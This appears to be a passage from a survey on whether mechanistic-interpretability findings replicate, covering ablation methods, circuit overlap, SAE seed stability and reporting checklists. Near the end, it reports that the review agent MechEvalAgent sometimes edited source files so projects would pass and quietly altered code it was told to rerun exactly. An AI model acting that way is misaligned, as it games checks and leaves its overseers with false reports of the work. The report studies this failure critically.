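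Initialization scale appears to matter in ordinary language models. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that smaller starting weights consistently improve pretraining, especially on tasks that demand reasoning. It describes weights that first condense into simple structures and later spread out into richer ones. This makes it plausible that initialization scale changes circuits, but the paper does not identify a circuit that changed.

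Of the settings that papers often omit, initialization scale is thus the most likely to spoil a replication. A researcher could rebuild the arithmetic model with a different scale, match the original's accuracy on every trained pair and find that the new model uses a different algorithm. This is less likely when both groups use the same software defaults, but defaults differ. The copies of GPT-2 small that Bali and colleagues trained started with a standard deviation of 0.029, while OpenAI's code for GPT-2 uses 0.02 for most weights. The difference may be harmless, but readers can't detect it from the name "GPT-2 small".

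### Which claims survive a change of seed

| Kind of claim | Example | Expected in a retrained copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Some head attends to the previous token | Yes, for simple and widely useful components |
| Timing | The head forms after about 2 billion tokens | Yes, to within a factor of about two |
| Location | The head is in layer 4 | Roughly, often in a neighbouring layer |
| Wiring | Four heads pass the answer along a certain route | Not reliably, even in small models |
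| Exact component | The head is number 11 in layer 4 | Only by chance |

Retrained networks do not always learn circuits with the same function. Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm for modular addition in all five of their networks, but Zhong and colleagues needed several tries to get a wide network with standard attention to learn the Pizza algorithm. The result seems to depend on how many good solutions the task and the architecture allow. Attending to the previous token helps any model predict text, so every copy learns to do it. A 12-layer model can carry out a chain of lookups in many ways, and three models learned three different ones.

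The evidence is weakest for the most cited circuits. None of these studies traces a complete language-model circuit, head by head, through a set of retrained copies. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit come from one set of GPT-2 small weights. If someone retrained GPT-2 small, we would expect head 9 of layer 9 to no longer move names, but the replication would fail if the new copy solved the task with no name-mover heads at all.

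## When the analysis settings change the result

Every experiment in the last five sections changed the model. But two researchers can also get different circuits or features from the same weights if they use different ablations, prompts, thresholds or seeds in the analysis. A replication that retrains the model often changes some of these settings too, so a mismatch could come from the model or from the analysis.

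### Three ablations, three rankings

Besides zero and mean ablation, researchers use resample ablation, a form of activation patching that replaces a component's output with its output on one other prompt.

The three ablation methods can give different answers about which component matters most. Suppose a small model computes the logit of "Mary" by summing the contributions of three heads. Head A adds 5 to the logit of any name on every prompt. Head B adds 3 on the prompt under study, and 1 and 2 on two reference prompts. Head C outputs 4 on the prompt under study, and 6 and −2 on the reference prompts. Its output passes through a ReLU neuron, which turns the −2 into 0. With nothing ablated, the logit is 12.

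| Head | Output on the prompt | Outputs on the reference prompts | Drop, zero ablation | Drop, mean ablation | Average drop, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 4 | 6 and −2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Head A ranks first under zero ablation, head C under mean ablation and head B under resample ablation. Mean and resample ablation leave head A's contribution in place because it is the same on every prompt. Head C's two reference outputs average 2, so mean ablation leaves a contribution of 2. Resample ablation leaves a contribution of 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3.

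None of these rankings is a mistake. Head A helps the model produce a name at all, and of the three methods, only zero ablation detects this. A researcher who only wants to know how the model chooses between names has good reason to leave head A out.

### One circuit, many faithfulness scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that go into an ablation test. These include the replacement value, which token positions to ablate, and whether to replace a component's output everywhere or only on its connection to one later component. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

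Miller and colleagues then retested the IOI circuit on the original GPT-2 small weights. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, which gave a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated connections at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This means the circuit alone favored the correct name more strongly than the whole model did, so it did not closely match the model's behavior.

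Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating every token position also lowered the score. Averaging over more reference prompts raised the score, which was also higher for prompts in which the repeated name came first.

The score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real prompts, the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The second method again gave much higher scores, and a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

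All these scores describe the same 26 heads, so they do not prove that Wang and colleagues would have found a different circuit with another method. Miller and colleagues think a different method might have produced a different circuit. They show how this could happen in a tiny transformer whose true algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from written code. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The second layer's attention head uses only token positions from one of its connections. Resampling leaves these positions intact because they are the same in every prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys them and the connection is found to be essential.

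An earlier comparison of three automatic search methods had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit, although all three used resampling or an approximation of it, so all three appeared to fall short. When Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to ablate single connections and graded all three against the circuit that resampling requires, every method got a perfect score.

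### New prompts, new circuits

A discovered circuit also depends on which prompts the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this for edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, average the estimates over a set of prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores.

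They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. For each task they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index,

$$J(E_1,E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the sets of connections. Two circuits of 20 connections that have 14 in common score 14/26, or 0.54. The circuit error in the table below is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

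| How the prompts changed | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the original dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Redrawing the original prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise, but such noise should affect a new dataset of the same size about equally, so the tests may have differed in some other way. The last row omits subject-verb agreement because the researchers did not paraphrase those prompts.

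For IOI in GPT-2 small, they also calculated the exact effect of each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean, and for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. That much variation doesn't necessarily make a circuit unstable, because even if the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts reduces the error to about 10% of the mean. But the last step either keeps or drops each connection, so a 10% error can change which connections are kept when their scores are close to the cut-off.

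Changing the method had larger effects. The comparison covered seven versions of the search, run on the same data in the instruction-tuned Llama model. One IOI circuit had an overlap of only 0.071 with the median circuit, meaning that circuits of nine and six connections shared just one. For greater-than, the lowest overlap was 0.086. Overlaps for subject-verb agreement were higher, between 0.53 and 1.

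The IOI figure is less alarming than it looks because none of those circuits worked well. They had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Poor circuits can easily differ even if good ones would not. The greater-than circuits are better evidence because most disagreed with the model on only about 20% of prompts. Méloux and colleagues also point out that their overlap measure treats all connections equally, so it could miss a stable core of connections if the rest vary.

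### Which heads serve as the control

To show that particular heads matter, researchers often remove the same number of random heads from the same layers as a control. The seed that picks the random heads is another analysis setting, and it explains the erratic results Xu got from random heads in Pythia 1B. With his first seed, removing them appeared to improve the model, raising accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. With eight more seeds, accuracy averaged only 8.02%. He tried to find which heads caused the jump but could not identify a consistent mechanism.

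In OLMo 1B, a model of similar size, accuracy was 0.90% with the first seed and averaged 1.12% with the other eight, compared with 1.00% for the intact model. One seed would have been enough for OLMo, although accuracy could not fall much in a model that gets only 20 of 2,000 prompts right. The main finding in Pythia 1B did not depend on the seed, because removing the induction heads brought accuracy close to zero. But a paper with only the first control could have reported that Pythia's other heads suppress induction.

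### A higher score for the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness to choose between circuits as well as to describe them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often it picks the wrong one in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They took pairs of equally large circuits and checked how often each gave the full model's answer on unseen prompts, with everything outside the circuit resampled. For greater-than, they counted any valid later year as correct. They then measured each circuit's faithfulness on other prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They counted a misranking when the circuit that did worse on the unseen prompts had the higher faithfulness score.

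Some pairs of circuits were made by swapping components of published circuits for others. On the greater-than task, faithfulness misranked 4.4% of these pairs with resample ablation and 53.4% of the same pairs with zero ablation. In the pairs misranked with zero ablation, the higher-ranked circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points worse on unseen prompts.

They also compared circuits that four automatic search methods had found in pretrained models. With resampling, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, depending on the method. The effect of these errors was small here, averaging about one or two percentage points.

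The zero-ablation result partly reflects how Geng and colleagues defined which circuit was better. Their test on unseen prompts uses resampling, so a circuit that does well under zero ablation may be doing well at a different task. That objection doesn't apply to the pairs that were misranked under resampling, though with 100 test prompts some of the smallest differences could be noise.

They suspect that a circuit's score depends partly on how well its components tolerate artificial signals from outside the circuit. To test this, they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 misranked pairs. In 96 pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking and also worked on fresh prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair and needed only one to succeed, so the experiment shows that outside signals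 can decide a ranking, but not that restoring the intact model's signals generally makes rankings more accurate.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

Better scoring may not lead everyone to the same circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could examine every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

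One study found 85 circuits in a network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, 536 different ways of assigning a logical step to every neuron in a circuit fitted the neurons' activity. The study also started with two algorithms and searched for places in the network that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

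As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

Some of the 85 circuits may differ only in parts that don't affect the output, and keeping only the smallest circuit would remove those parts. But Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether a single explanation is necessary. Someone who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably.

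Language models are much larger than these networks and learn many tasks at once, so the counts do not apply to them. But the backup heads in GPT-2 small show that more than one circuit can score well in a language model too. If two research groups report different but faithful circuits for the same weights, neither has necessarily made an error, and their disagreement is not evidence that an architecture detail went unreported.

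### Matching features between sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has its own random seed, which sets its starting weights. To test the seed's effect, researchers train several SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and look for features that recur. The order of the features is arbitrary, so researchers compare each feature's decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Two features match if the cosine similarity of their vectors is high enough.

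Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found seed dependence in three language models and several types of SAE, and it was stronger in TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, than in the standard type with an L1 penalty. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

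Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, calculated a separate figure for every feature. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For feature $i$ of one SAE, with decoder vector $e_i$, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(e_i,\,e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big]$$

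The bracket is 1 if SAE $k$ has a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and 0 otherwise. Two features can match the same partner, but requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly identical results.

The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of them, and 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. These figures are better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but they come from a different model and a much smaller SAE.

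| SAE type | Features active at once | Variation explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (L1 penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The standard SAE gave the most repeatable features but the least accurate reconstruction. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the main TopK design, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

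### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Unstable features, the ones that fail to reappear, seem to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues found that they were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features. To allow for this, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still had much less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Automatic descriptions of unstable features were often about word fragments, while those of stable features were more often about phrases.

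But unstable features are more than noise. Two SAEs can cover the same region of activation space (a subspace) with different sets of features, just as a position on a map can be given as distances north and east or as distances along two other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs.

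The effect also appeared in artificial data with 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in unrelated directions, and SAEs trained with different seeds recovered them almost every time. Another 20 lay in a single plane, and the corresponding SAE features reappeared only about 25% of the time.

In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much bigger than a plane. By one measure of effective dimension, the unstable features span about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two subspaces that large will overlap considerably by chance, but a classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their directions did almost as well on another's, which would be unlikely if the overlap were only chance.

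Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs. A control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that it is worth checking for. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features reappeared across seeds, yet automatic descriptions of the features could still score well, so a convincing description doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

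They also built a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across several SAEs. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK SAE.

### A guarantee against changes in the data

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for circuits and adds a mathematical guarantee. It starts with any circuit-finding method and a set of examples. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. Each run counts as a vote for or against including each component in the circuit. The procedure includes a component if more than a share $\tau$ of the votes are for it, and excludes it if more than $\tau$ are against it. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out.

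The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose another researcher adds, removes or replaces $r$ examples. With probability $p^r$, random deletion removes all the affected examples, and what is left is then the same for both researchers. The share of votes for a component can therefore differ by at most $1-p^r$. A component that had more than $\tau$ of the votes keeps a majority as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)$ is at least one half, which gives

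$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues usually set $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$, meaning the guarantee covers one changed example. They reached $r=59$ with larger datasets, but at the same threshold this requires deleting about 99% of the examples in each run. The true shares are estimated from 1,000 runs, so the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty.

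This argument does not support the theorem as worded, which is that the certified decision itself stays the same. Suppose a component wins every vote, and someone adds an example that always causes the method to reject it. With $p=0.6$, the component now wins only the 60% of votes in which the new example is deleted. That is still a majority but less than 95%, so the full procedure would abstain.

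In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits were as accurate as those from a variant of EAP, with 58% fewer connections on IOI and 75% fewer on greater-than. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits for recognizing a class of object reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified ones.

This procedure addresses the instability that Méloux and colleagues found when they redrew their prompts, at least for small changes. It doesn't cover a different ablation, a different scoring method or a retrained model. If the underlying method makes the same mistake on nearly every subset, the certified result will contain that mistake.

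### Separating the model from the analysis

A researcher can find out whether a mismatch comes from the model or the analysis by varying one at a time. The first step is to repeat the analysis on the original weights with new prompts, new seeds and other reasonable settings, which shows how much results differ when the model has not changed. The second step is to run the same analysis on several retrained copies of the model. For the complete IOI circuit, researchers appear to have taken only the first step.

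Suppose repeated analyses of one model give circuits with an average overlap of 0.56. If circuits from two retrained copies also overlap by about 0.56, there is no sign that retraining changed anything. An overlap of 0.2 would suggest that the copies differ. The researcher has to match up the two copies' heads before making this comparison. SAEs need a similar baseline. If two SAEs trained on the same model share only 30% of their features, a 30% overlap between SAEs trained on two different copies is no evidence that the copies differ.

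Identical settings can affect the analysis differently across models, since a threshold that captures the complete circuit in one model may miss half of it in another. Xu selected induction heads by how strongly they attend to the token to be copied. In Pythia 1B, lowering his threshold from 50 times the background level to 30 increased the circuit from three heads to six and removed most of the little accuracy that was left. In OLMo 1B, two heads above 100 times the background already accounted for almost the whole effect.

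Testing one copy's circuit in another can reveal this kind of error. Xu's procedure picked heads in the first layer of one retrained copy of a small model and heads in the last two layers of another. Removing the heads picked in the second copy from the first had almost no effect, so that difference was in the weights. But removing the heads picked in the first copy from the second cut its accuracy from 53% to 25%, so the procedure may have missed part of the second copy's circuit. However, the control removed random heads only from the last two layers, so removing any four first-layer heads might have done the same damage.

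## Proposals for what papers should report

A replicator who gets a different result needs to know how the original researchers set up the model and the analysis to tell which one the difference comes from. Conferences already ask authors for some of this information.

### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, rejects without review any submission that lacks its checklist. The checklist has 16 questions, and four of them directly concern replication. Authors answer each question yes, no or n/a and can add a short explanation.

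| Question | What authors have to provide | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Some workable way for others to reproduce or verify the results | A full description of the architecture, unless it is the paper's contribution |
| 5. Code and data | Code, data and exact commands | All of it, with a reason |
| 6. Experimental details | Data splits, hyperparameters and how the authors chose them | Less important details, if they are in an appendix or the code |
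| 7. Statistical significance | Error bars and the source of the variation they measure | Error bars, if they would take too much computing |

An interpretability paper usually contributes an explanation, so the request for a full architecture rarely applies to it. Its authors could answer yes to all four questions and still omit details needed for replication. Suppose they train one small transformer, release the code and report error bars over 1,000 prompts. The error bars are correct, but they don't show whether the result would hold in a retrained copy. The authors can also leave the initialization scale in the code without reporting it in the paper, and question 6 does not cover the type of ablation or the threshold for keeping a component in the circuit.

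The first two questions on the list address overbroad claims. NeurIPS asks authors to match their claims to how far the results can be expected to generalize, and to discuss the limits of testing on a few datasets or with a few runs. It doesn't specify how many models would justify a claim about transformers in general.

### Have checklists improved replication?

There is good evidence that checklists change what authors report, but little on whether they make results easier to replicate. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of computational social science, notes that most research on checklists measures reporting quality rather than whether anyone reproduced the results.

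The largest analysis, *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023), examined checklists from 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Submissions reported hyperparameters, summary statistics and computation used more often than papers from before the checklist. Some of that increase may not be real, because researchers had checked the older papers by hand, while the newer figures are self-reported. At NeurIPS 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it.

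Submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than this trend would predict. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors ticked every box without checking. Reviewers rated submissions with a code link 0.30 points more reproducible on a five-point scale, the largest difference for any checklist item, but these ratings reflect only how reproducible a paper looked to them.

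*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that voluntary disclosure is not enough. It cites a 2018 survey of 400 AI papers by Gundersen and Kjensmo, in which the average paper documented only 20% to 30% of the variables needed to reproduce it. But one of the survey's two conferences, AAAI, did not require a checklist until 2021. The survey shows how much authors left out when they were not asked to report it, so it is not evidence that checklists fail.

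### Stability scores for circuits

Several groups have proposed reporting rules specifically for interpretability. Méloux and colleagues want every circuit paper to repeat their test with redrawn prompts and report the average overlap between the resulting circuits and the coefficient of variation of the circuit error (its standard deviation divided by its mean).

Papers need to report how much both circuit error and overlap vary, because a circuit's score can be more stable than its structure. When researchers redrew the prompts, the coefficient of variation was 0.12 for circuit error and 0.34 for overlap. Anyone who tracked only the error would have underestimated how much the circuits changed.

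An average overlap can also mislead. Suppose 100 searches find circuit A 50 times and circuit B 50 times, and the two share no connections. The average overlap is about 0.5, the same as if every pair of circuits shared half their connections. Méloux and colleagues sometimes saw separate clusters of overlap scores in GPT-2 small, so a plot of all the scores would be more informative than the average.

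They also ask researchers to vary the analysis settings and to disclose when a mechanism appears only under particular settings. In one test, they added random noise to the prompts' token embeddings. Circuits in GPT-2 small were least consistent at a noise level of about 0.2, so a study that used only that level would have made the circuits look unusually unstable.

### Comparisons with random networks

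*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing many brain locations. In the paper's AI example, a simple classifier could partly infer the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of a language model with random weights.

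It proposes running the same analysis on randomized versions of the network. If $T$ is the score for the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ are the scores for $B$ randomized ones, the standard test gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the randomized networks that score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 randomized networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048, which just passes the usual threshold of 0.05. If even one of the 20 matches the trained network, the value rises to 0.095.

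Randomizing all of a model's weights tests whether the result depends on training at all, while randomizing a single block tests whether it depends on what that block learned. A partly trained checkpoint can show whether the result was present before the model learned the task.

The test also depends on the model's description. A random network has to have the same architecture as the original and should use the same initialization scale, since larger random weights give sharper attention patterns. A public model's files usually contain the architecture but not always the initialization scale.

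*The Dead Salmons* calls this test a low bar, because several incompatible circuits can all beat a random network. When several explanations fit, it recommends reporting all of them. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues support reporting feature stability alongside reconstruction error for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Their standard SAE had the most stable features but the worst reconstruction, so reporting only the error would make it look like the worst choice. Papers should also report the SAE's size, because Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

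### Stating what the claim covers

Trott distinguishes research that describes one model from research that uses a model as a sample of a wider population. If the aim is to describe GPT-2 small, a list of its heads may be enough. A paper that makes a general claim has to specify the population and the respect in which its members should match. His own population includes only small Pythia models.

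Papers should report their inputs with the same care. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt. In GPT-2 the circuits depended strongly on the order of the two names, while in Pythia-160M they depended more on small changes of wording. A single "IOI circuit" is therefore an average over the templates the researcher chose.

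In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose that authors who make causal claims list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if it were false. For activation patching, one assumption is that the intervention does not activate a dormant parallel circuit, as happens with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a section on such assumptions. But their coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed sections in the full papers. In a separate audit of the main text of ten papers, six partly discussed their assumptions.

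*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes that researchers develop guidelines together on a public platform, which would also collect failed replications and small corrections. Its main example is a pair of peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how networks learn group operations, such as modular addition. A third paper found that both accounts were partly right but could not be compared directly because of the methods used. Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and easy to revise, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor.

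### Review by rerunning the code

Bai and colleagues released the AI agent MechEvalAgent in February 2026. It tests whether a project's code runs and does what the paper describes, then repeats the experiments without seeing the report. A second agent compares the new results with the original ones. It also tests whether the finding holds for new examples or another model.

The test of MechEvalAgent covered 30 projects. AI agents produced ten replications of known results and ten answers to open questions, and people wrote the other ten projects. Human experts found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of them and reported 51 more. In one human-written project, the code for two of the published experiments was missing. In an AI-written project, removing the supposed circuit did 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

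The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the experts on over 80% of checks, compared with about 45% for versions that could only read it. The agent typically took under half an hour for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours.

The 51 extra failures are less certain than the 67. Only one expert, a member of the research team, reviewed each project. The agent also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. If a check wrongly fails 10% of the time, three independent runs would produce a false alarm 27% of the time.

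MechEvalAgent also made mistakes. It missed 20 failures that the experts found, including one where an AI researcher presented a score from a single task as the average over all its tasks. In early runs it sometimes edited the source files so that a project would pass, despite instructions not to. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it sometimes ran only some of the functions or quietly changed the copy. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to files and tracked every change, but they say following instructions remains a problem.

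*Mechanist* (2026) covers a harder version of the task, in which AI systems design their own experiments to test claims from 16 interpretability papers. Three human experts and two AI models scored the systems' work, so the scores measure how reliable the systems are, not whether the 16 papers are sound.

MechEvalAgent is unlikely to notice an architecture choice that is missing from a paper but present in the paper's code, because the agent has access to both. A simple variation could find such gaps by giving an agent only the paper's text and having it write a configuration file for the model. The authors would then compare that file with their own. Any setting the agent had to guess would be a gap in the paper's description.

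### A minimum list

The list below combines these proposals with the experiments in earlier sections, ordered by strength of evidence. "Strong" means that researchers changed little else and saw a clear effect across many runs or prompts.

| What to state | Effect that justifies it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Type of ablation, what it replaces, and how the score is averaged | The same IOI circuit scored 87% or well over 100% on the same weights | Strong |
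| Prompt templates, filters, and overlap when the prompts are redrawn | Circuits from redrawn prompts overlapped by 0.56 on average | Strong |
| SAE type, size and seeds, and the share of features that recur | SAEs that differed only in seed shared 30% of their features in Llama 3 8B | Strong |
| Exact model and checkpoint, and the models and inputs the claim covers | Boosting two heads raised factual answers from 5% to 46% in GPT-2 small, but from 15% to 22% in Llama 3.1 | Strong for the models tested |
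| Result of the same analysis on a randomized network | SAE features from a random GPT-2 still got convincing descriptions | Strong for SAEs and classifiers |
| Number of trained copies, and how many showed the result | One recipe gave three different circuits in three models | Strong in small models |
| Initialization scale | Changed whether a model combined two operations or memorized pairs | Strong on artificial tasks |
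| Width, and the number and size of query and key-value heads | Width and attention strength moved networks between the Clock and the Pizza | Moderate; small models |
| Position encoding, including where it enters and any RoPE settings | Removing RoPE from global layers nearly halved positional answers | Moderate; apparently one run per design |
| Normalization, and how the analysis treats it | Placement changed when networks generalized; freezing it gave a 49% average error in heads' direct effects | Moderate; little sign of a different algorithm |
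| Optimizer, weight decay and length of training | Heads matched better between copies with weight decay | Moderate; flatter attention may explain it |
| Bias terms, hardware and software versions | Two runs with identical settings learned different numbers of frequencies | Weak; one pair of runs |

Analysis settings rank above architecture choices in the table partly because they take much less compute to test. Researchers can rerun an ablation thousands of times on one model, but testing each new position encoding requires more training. A lower rank therefore often reflects less testing.

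A paper can state each of these settings in about a line, so even the lowest-ranked belongs in an appendix. The ranking is more useful for deciding which settings to vary. A researcher with a day of computing time would learn more by changing the ablation method and the prompts than by training a second model with different normalization.

### The list for one small model

The main modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues shows how short the completed list can be.

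| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network adds by combining sines and cosines of a few frequencies; similar results at other depths, prime moduli and amounts of training data |
| Ablation | Remove the key frequencies from the logits, then separately remove everything else; compare the losses |
| Inputs | All 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113, with 30% used for training |
| Trained copies | Five, all with the same algorithm but different sets of three to five frequencies |
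| Initialization scale | Not in the setup section; readers need the released code |
| Size | One layer, width 128, four heads of size 32, 512 MLP neurons |
| Position encoding | Learned vectors |
| Normalization | None |
| Training | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1; generalizes after about 10,000 epochs |
| Bias terms | Present in the MLP, according to an appendix |

The list would also need a random baseline, which is easy to calculate here. Modulus 113 allows 56 frequencies, so in random embeddings each would account for about 1.8% of the variance on average, and the four largest would together account for about 8%. In 575-lab's rebuilt network, four frequencies accounted for 92%.

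The entry for the claim could now include a warning that Zhong and colleagues later found the Pizza algorithm in a much wider network. Such lists therefore need updating after publication, as Lan and colleagues propose for their guidelines.

### Objections

Such a list is useful even when a paper releases its code. The code has to specify every setting, so someone who can run it does not need the list, but code can go missing or stop working. Over 90% of the projects that Bai and colleagues checked had at least one reproducibility failure, although most of those projects were written by AI. Code also contains hundreds of settings without showing which ones matter, and a reader comparing ten papers will not open ten repositories. Authors could generate most of the list automatically from their configuration files, which would save work and prevent copying errors. *The Model Organism Lottery*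 (2026), a study of how training methods affect the interpretability of purpose-built test models, goes further and releases all its trained models along with the code.

Authors may tick boxes without checking their papers, as the all-"yes" submissions suggest. This is harder when the form asks for values instead of asking "Did you describe the architecture?", because a program can compare an answer like "four heads of size 32" with the code.

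The cost of training extra seeds is the most serious objection for large models, because almost nobody can train a frontier model twice. But most of the list does not require extra seeds. *The Dead Salmons* points out that randomizing one block or rotating the activations needs no retraining, and that researchers can redraw prompts using activations they have already saved. When others have released several seeds, analyzing them can take little compute. Trott, for example, ran all 36 of his Pythia models on a 2022 Mac laptop. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists multiple seeds as a feature of an ideal shared test model. If a model has been trained only once, the paper should report one seed.

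Some claims do not need to be replicated across models. If a company wants to know why its own chatbot gives dangerous advice, the explanation only has to hold for that chatbot, not for a retrained copy. The entries on ablation, prompts and random baselines still apply, because the explanation can be wrong even about that model.

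## What released checkpoints can settle

A researcher who can download a trained model does not have to rebuild it from a description. Some groups publish much more than the final weights, and each additional item allows a different test.

| Release | Question it can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Does the same analysis give the same result again? | The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small |
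| Intermediate checkpoints | When does a circuit form, and does it last? | Name movers in Pythia-160M |
| Several seeds | Does the circuit recur in retrained copies? | Previous-token heads in 36 Pythia models |
| Matched models that differ in one choice | Does that choice change the circuit? | RoPE removed from global layers |

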